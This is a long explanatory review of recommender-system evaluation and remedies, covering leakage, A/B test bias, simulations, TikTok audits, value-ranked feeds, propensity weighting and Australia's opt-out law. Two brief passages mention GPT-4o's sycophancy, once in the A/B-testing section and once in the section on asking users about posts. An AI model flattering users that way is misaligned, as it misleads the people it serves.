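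Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of this leakage in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*. Using ten years of data from each of four datasets, they tested four models on people whose last action fell in the fifth or seventh year. They then added later years to the training data one at a time. In the worst case, on Amazon electronics reviews, about 20% of a model's recommendations were for products that nobody had reviewed by the time of the test.

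Adding future data had an unpredictable effect on accuracy. One model, NeuMF, scored as much as 89.5% higher on Amazon music and as much as 38.1% lower on Amazon electronics. The best-scoring model also changed with the amount of future data added. The music training set grew about sixfold, so some of the gain probably came from having more data, whatever its date, but a real system wouldn't have had that extra data.

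Leakage can hide the kind of decay seen in the Spotify test. The fix is to train on data from before a certain date and test on later data. Only about 12% of 85 papers from leading conferences in 2017–2019 did this, according to figures that Ji and colleagues cite. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that splits by time have become more common, though leave-one-out remains one of the most widely used methods for sequence models.

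Some datasets remain unsuitable even when split at a cut-off date. *SplitLight* (2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting such splits, found that 83% of the test users in one MovieLens dataset were absent from the training period under a standard cut-off. Such data can be used to test recommendations for new users, but they provide little evidence of whether a model of a person stays accurate over time.

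### A week with live users

A live comparison, or A/B test, gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a system and measures how they react, so the results don't depend on guesses about items nobody saw. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) advises running most such tests for at least a week, to cover every day of the week.

A week-long test can measure clicks, but it is too short for much of the recommender's learning. A new version typically starts with a model trained on the old system's logs. If it serves 1% of users and the two versions share their data, 99% of the new training data still come from the old version. The test therefore compares two ways of using nearly the same information, and can't show how each version would behave after months of learning from its own recommendations. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, argue in *Algorithm Adaptation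 Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) that such tests often favour the current system.

Early reactions can also mislead, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Shared training data cause another problem, because each group's reactions affect what the other group sees. Suppose a new version of a feed shows more recent posts. Many of these are poor, so people would like 9% of the posts they see, compared with 10% in the old version. But the model learns from their reactions which recent posts are good. If everyone used the new version, this knowledge would add 4 percentage points to the share of posts people like.

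| Design | New version | Old version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same version | 13% | 10% | +3 |
| Half get each, shared training data | 11% | 12% | −1 |
| Half get each, separate training data | 11% | 10% | +1 |

In the usual test, shown in the second row, half the users explore and both versions gain 2 points from what the model learns. The old version scores higher because it gets this benefit without showing its users the poor posts, so the company would reject a change that would have helped. Keeping the two versions' data separate correctly shows a benefit but understates it, because the new version learns from only half the users.

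Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias". In their simulations, it usually distorted the results and, in the worst cases, exaggerated almost tenfold how often people accepted recommendations. Separating the data reduced the bias. Splitting both users and items between the versions also reduced it, but this leaves each version with fewer items to recommend. Assigning each cluster of similar users to a single version helped too, but this makes the estimates less precise.

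Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a test that boosted recent posts in a quarter of countries on a large commercial recommender. Among the countries without the boost, those whose users had similar tastes to users in the boosted countries also engaged more with recent posts. This is what we'd expect if the recommender had applied what it learned in one country to another. But the similarities between countries weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers accept that the evidence isn't fully rigorous. Luo and colleagues faced the same kind of spillover in the sleep-reminder experiment.

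A better live test would keep each group's training data separate and run for months. Even then, friends in different groups could influence each other, and a measure based on clicks would not show whether people regretted their engagement.

### Fifty rounds instead of one

Simulations are a cheaper way to study what happens after a test would normally end. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran recommenders for 50 rounds on film, music and product data. In each round, every simulated user picked and rated one of 30 recommendations, and the researchers then retrained the recommenders.

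Recommendations across the population became more concentrated under almost every algorithm, and several of the more accurate algorithms also came to recommend a smaller part of the catalogue. On data from the review site Epinions, each round added about one rating per product on average, but the recommended products gained ratings much faster. A single test at the start would have missed these trends.

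The simulated users chose at random from the list and usually gave about four stars, whatever the item. This makes the exact rates of narrowing unreliable. It also makes the accuracy scores hard to interpret, because Holzleitner and colleagues tested each model on a random fifth of all the ratings so far. By the end, more than half of the Epinions ratings came from the recommender's own lists, so a model could score well by predicting its own earlier suggestions.

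Retraining raises a different question: does a model adapt to new behaviour without losing what it knew? Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a way to measure both. They train one model on an earlier period and another on the earlier and later periods together, then test both models on each period:

stability = 1 − (old model's score on the earlier period − retrained model's score on the earlier period)

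plasticity = retrained model's score on the later period − old model's score on the later period

They tried this on Goodreads book reviews, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. To create a sudden change, they relabelled half of the books in the 2014 data so that the models would treat them as new. The score was the share of users for whom a hidden book appeared in the top 20 recommendations.

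| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation (BPR) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF | 1.008 | 0.276 |

Retraining raised the score on the later period by about 28 percentage points for matrix factorisation, but by only 18 for nearest neighbours. A stability score above 1 means that training on 2014 data helped to predict 2013, which the researchers acknowledge is itself a form of leakage.

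These are preliminary results from one dataset with fewer than 1,500 users. The relabelling also resembles a change in the catalogue more than a change in a person, because a model trained only on earlier data can't recommend a label that doesn't appear in that data. Researchers could measure how well models adapt to individuals by changing the tastes of some simulated users while keeping the catalogue the same.

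### Repeating the TikTok audits

Of the three tests, only outside audits don't rely on the platform's cooperation or on old public datasets, but they describe a platform only at the time of the audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated two earlier audits, one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and colleagues, to see how long such results last.

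In January and February 2025, researchers ran pairs of sock-puppet accounts on TikTok that behaved alike except for one factor, such as location, watch time, likes or follows. Each scenario had four sessions of 250 videos, though TikTok blocked some accounts before they finished.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following accounts | Watching videos for longer |
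| Effect of watching past 75% of a video | Little further change | Strong if the account watched it four times over |
| Similarity between feeds of accounts that behaved alike | About 35% | About 10% |
| Videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last result roughly held. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the researchers had also changed their method. They updated the accounts' interests and fixed a flaw in the earlier work, in which some accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos.

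Their result about following is also uncertain. They requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law, and it included nearly all the videos watched but no likes or follows for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website. Following may have seemed to have little effect because TikTok never registered it. The evidence that watching mattered most is also weak, since watching made the paired feeds only one or two percentage points less alike.

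The repeat took about nine person-months, and much of that work was getting the audit to run. One earlier team's code was no longer available, and the other's lacked essential parts. Some of the original accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok changed its web pages several times during the study, and it banned five accounts before the study ended and 15 afterwards.

Findings like these become outdated because the algorithm, the videos and the website all change. If a later audit gets a different result, nobody can tell which change caused it without copies of the videos from the first audit. Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeating audits regularly with shared code and data, which would also reveal gradual changes in the feed.

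### Automated accounts and donated histories

Sock-puppet accounts are better than donated user histories for finding out what makes a feed change, because researchers can change one action at a time. But *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues that sock-puppet accounts lack the authenticity and diversity of real ones, and uses histories that people downloaded and donated. These histories record what TikTok showed each person, how long they watched and what they liked, often over months. They can reveal unusual feeds that no researcher would have thought to simulate, such as those of people with eating disorders.

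A donated history doesn't show what the person would have seen if they had behaved differently. The donors are volunteers, who may not resemble other users. A donation also contains only what the platform exports, so it may lack records such as the likes and follows that were missing in the 2025 audit.

Researchers can combine the two approaches. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) ran a fixed set of searches and videos through real people's YouTube accounts, keeping each person's history but controlling what happened next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead gave real viewing histories to bots. To detect engagement that people don't endorse, researchers would also have to ask the account holders which videos they were glad to have seen.

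## Which remedies have been tested, and do they work?

Asking people which videos they were glad to have seen can reveal a problem, but the platform still has to fix it. Researchers have tested some remedies on live users and others only in simulation. Results can also vary from case to case. Targeting by estimated effects worked better than targeting by risk for the student aid reminders, but not in most of the later trials.

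### Ranking posts by people's values

If engagement is the wrong goal for a feed, one alternative is to rank posts by what people say they value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on X. A language model labels each post for the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, and each value has a weight, which can be negative:

score = Σ (weight of the value × how far the post expresses it)

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, the researchers took one of the person's most important values and used it to rank roughly 270 posts from that person's "For You" feed on X. They showed the person the top 20 beside the first 20 in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of that value.

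People chose correctly 76.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so we would expect this result if they recognised the value in about half the rounds and guessed in the rest. Caring was easy to recognise (89.7%), but people did no better than chance (47.1%) on interpersonal conformity, the theory's term for avoiding upsetting other people.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. After correcting for guesses as before, people recognised their feed in about 45% of rounds with one slider and 23% with several. Someone who asks for more caring, less status-seeking and a little more nature may therefore hardly notice a change in their feed.

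The experiments show that a language model can find most of these values in posts, but they are weaker evidence that the new feeds are better, because someone who dislikes tradition could still spot the feed with more of it. The researchers didn't ask which feed people preferred or measure whether people would keep using the new feeds. The method is also limited to reordering posts that X's algorithm has already selected.

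### Turning down the loudest accounts

A second approach reduces the influence of the few people who post the most extreme material. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking software. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election, and analysed about 20 million posts. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, another was chronological, and a third, "diversified" feed gave less prominence to extreme and very prolific accounts.

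Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election, Bluesky users with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological feed. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and moral outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

The drop in toxicity is hard to interpret because the university's two descriptions of how the diversified feed worked differ. Kellogg Insight reports that the software made no decisions about content and only reduced the reach of certain accounts. The Northwestern announcement adds that the researchers designed it to make toxic posts less likely to appear. If so, part of the drop was a direct result of that design.

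The greater enjoyment is a more informative result, because the experiment's design did not guarantee it. But the researchers compared the diversified feed with their own engagement feed, which may be a poor substitute for a commercial one. Their engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm increased engagement. The experiment therefore can't show that people would enjoy a diversified feed more than the one TikTok or Instagram gives them, or that a company could adopt it without losing engagement.

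### Less polarisation, worse experiences

Stray and colleagues made a more realistic comparison in their six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, because a browser extension altered people's real feeds while the control group kept their ordinary ones. The table shows the average effect of the five rankings they tested and the separate effects of three of them, in standard deviations. The researchers measured experience with four survey questions about what people had recently encountered on social media.

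| Ranking | Change in polarisation | Change in reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | −0.042 | Not significant |
| Add news from a range of credible outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 |

On average, the rankings slightly reduced people's hostility to the other party but also made their experience of social media slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the experience worsened because news can be unpleasant to read and because the new posts may have replaced ones people valued. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones came closest to avoiding this trade-off. Promoting constructive posts alone did not significantly reduce polarisation, but the difference between these two rankings could be due to chance.

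The rankings had little effect on how long people actively used the platforms. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. These figures cover only use on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The increase on X suggests that its usual ranking wasn't maximising the time people spent there.

Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation only just passed the usual threshold for significance. If the outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one passing by luck. The finding is more credible because it fits Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. That experiment also tested the reverse. When the researchers amplified hostile posts, hostility to the other party rose, as The Decoder's *Study shows how feed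 ranking shapes political hostility* reports.

Even if the effect is real, reducing polarisation is a different goal from giving people what they would endorse. The researchers chose to reduce polarisation because they thought it would benefit society. The news ranking shows that the two goals can conflict. It also didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

### Asking people about individual posts

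Platforms can also ask users directly whether a post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises the eight-hour industry workshop that Milli and colleagues cited, where participants discussed 20 propositions about such signals. It concludes that these signals have much unrealised potential, but that the quantity and quality of the data are serious obstacles.

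If a service asks a question after one video in 10,000, someone who watches 100 videos a day would get a question about every 100 days, which is too rarely to learn their tastes. The service would have to train a model on everyone's answers, predict how this person would answer about each video, and give that prediction a weight in the ranking score.

This changes the goal, but the prediction is still correlational. It can be wrong about a person for the same reasons a predicted click can, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. The workshop's conclusions also rest on participants' experience inside companies, which outsiders can't check.

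Asking people for their judgements can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference, anger fell, but so did the number of tweets from political opponents. Thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A more modest option is to keep engagement as the goal and correct a misleading signal, as X says it has done with replies.

### Correcting a log that the system has shaped

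Changing a system's goal doesn't help if the system learns only from reactions to its own top picks. Exploring other items can help, but recommending them at random reduces engagement. Netflix estimates that making all recommendations random would reduce engagement by 16%, so randomising one in a hundred would reduce it by about 0.16% if the loss is proportional.

Exploration can also make a system better at pursuing a bad goal. That may have happened during the sleep campaign on the Chinese video app, when people stayed up later watching.

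Rarely shown items still account for few of the logged reactions. Inverse-propensity weighting compensates by weighting each reaction by 1 divided by the probability that the system would show that item to that person. Netflix uses this idea to estimate what a title adds.

Suppose a service has 100 horror fans, who would all rate a certain film 5, and 100 other users, who would all rate it 2. The true average is 3.5, but the service shows the film mostly to the fans.

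| Group | Chance of seeing the film | Ratings in the log | Rating | Weight of each rating | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 80% | 80 | 5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| Other users | 10% | 10 | 2 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 100 |

The plain average of the log is (80 × 5 + 10 × 2)/90 = 4.67. The weighted average is (100 × 5 + 100 × 2)/200 = 3.5, which is correct.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because ten people now represent a hundred. If one of them had rated the film 5 instead of 2, the estimate would have risen to 3.65. An equally large change in one fan's rating would have moved it by only about 0.02. If the service had never shown the film to anyone outside the fan group, the method would fail because there would be no ratings from outside the group to weight.

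### Breaking the loop in simulation

Causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) applies this kind of weighting to systems that keep retraining. Krauth and colleagues prove that, in their model, adjusting for the system's previous predictions is enough, because the feedback loop operates only through them. A platform can calculate the necessary probabilities because its own software chooses the recommendations.

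Ordinary weighting fails if a service never recommends the same film to someone twice, because the probability of a repeat is zero. For the times when the film wasn't recommended, CAFL uses the rating the person gave when it was, which assumes they would have given the same rating at any other time. The version that Krauth and colleagues tested can correct mistakes about people with stable tastes, but it isn't designed for people whose tastes have been changed by the recommendations. Krauth and colleagues suggest extending it with a model in which preferences vary over time.

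In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction. In other simulations, CAFL was usually less accurate than a model trained on randomly chosen items.

CAFL also made different users' recommendations less alike in the simulation based on film ratings, but more alike in the re-creation of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. In the re-creation, the feedback loop had been keeping users' recommendations different, and CAFL removed that influence along with the errors. A platform that wants variety between users therefore can't rely on better estimates to produce it.

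All of this evidence comes from simulated users who rate only what the system recommends. Real people also search for films and hear about them from friends. The platform doesn't control those routes, so it can't use its recommendation probabilities to correct for them.

### Removing clues about the listener

A model trained on a log can also learn patterns that stop working when it scores items for new people. Suppose Spotify's old recommender mostly gave one record label's tracks to listeners who rarely skip anything. Those tracks would have few skips in the log, even if the label made no difference. A model that attributed this to the label would overrate the label's tracks for everyone else.

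Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, tried to prevent this by changing what the model stores about each track. They train the list of numbers that represents a track to maximise

information about the reaction, given the listener − *λ* × information about the listener

Each track's numbers should help to predict a reaction when combined with information about the listener, but they shouldn't make it possible to identify the listener. The researchers therefore train a second network to match tracks with listeners from these numbers, while training the main model to make the matching as hard as possible. The main model receives information about the listener separately, so its predictions remain personal.

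The setting *λ* controls the strength of the penalty. Too strong a penalty would remove useful information. A track's genre, for example, is a clue to who is likely to be listening, but it also affects whether they enjoy the track.

The researchers first tested the method with simulated clicks on real users and videos from a public dataset. They added a feature to each video that had no effect on clicks but was linked to the type of user in the training data. They then tested the models with the link intact and with the feature assigned at random. The score is the chance that a model ranks a clicked video above an unclicked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

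| Method | Link intact | Link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Spotify's method | 0.722 | 0.721 |

The ordinary model relied on the misleading feature and became less accurate without it. Inverse-propensity weighting prevented this, but it added noise that lowered accuracy when the link was intact, even though the researchers supplied the exact probabilities. Spotify's method lost almost no accuracy in either case.

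The new model performed about as well as the old one on logged data, but better in a live test on personalised playlists with millions of users. Over two weeks, it increased tracks played by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. These gains are small, but Felekis and colleagues say they are of the same order as those from completely rebuilding the playlist ranker.

This is the strongest live evidence for any of the causal corrections discussed here, and it supports the warning that offline tests can miss real improvements. The reason for the improvement is less certain, because the theory assumes data on every relevant confounder, which the researchers accept is almost certainly untrue at Spotify. A live test also can't show which patterns the model stopped using, so the new training method might have helped for some other reason.

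The test also doesn't show that the model now describes each listener correctly, because the results are averages. Two weeks is too short to show whether the model stays accurate as people change. The researchers judged success by engagement, so the test can't show whether people were glad of the extra listening.

### Letting people switch recommendations off

Governments can require platforms to let people avoid the recommender altogether. Australia's government published a draft law to do this in September 2026, and parliament passed the final version on 25 November. Its "My Feed, My Way" rule will let Australians opt out of personalised recommendations in their default social media feeds, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever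 is higher. Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* adds that people over 16 will be able to choose a feed of posts from accounts they follow, and that the law takes effect 12 months after it passed.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had warned against a chronological feed. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction drops sharply, because posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

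The results of the 2020 election experiment on Facebook and Instagram make a large fall in engagement plausible. But "as much as 50%" is a maximum, and the average fall could be much smaller.

Constantin replies that the law's supporters see time on the platform as the harm, so the drop in use that Mosseri warns about is what they want. This is a fair answer on engagement but not on satisfaction. If people like the chronological feed less, they are worse off in that respect, even if they spend less time on it.

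Whether Australian users would also be less satisfied depends on whose satisfaction Instagram measured. If it assigned people to a chronological feed, many of them wouldn't have wanted one. Under Australia's new law, people who opt out of recommendations may be happier with the result, and everyone else can keep their recommendations. A better test would offer the choice to a random half of users and compare the satisfaction of the two halves, counting those who declined. Companies have a year to run this test before the law takes effect.

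Few people may use an opt-out. In The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering, worries that social media has made people passive and used to default settings. The European Union has required large platforms to offer an opt-out since 2023, but analysts told the newspaper that companies had got around the rule, for example by making the option hard to find. Australia's September draft required a pop-up message to prevent this.

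Opting out can also replace one problem with another. In the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds showed people more material from untrustworthy sources. Some of the algorithm's influence remains after opting out if people keep following accounts they found through it, as they did in the X experiment.

A "not interested" button lets people correct a feed without giving up recommendations. It helps in Shirali's model, but only because the algorithm there responds to it. On a real platform, the company decides how much weight to give the button, and X has changed that weight repeatedly.

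Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders give people much finer control but take more effort to use. Some participants who could adjust only a few values found it hard to decide which mattered most, while some who could adjust all 19 felt overwhelmed.
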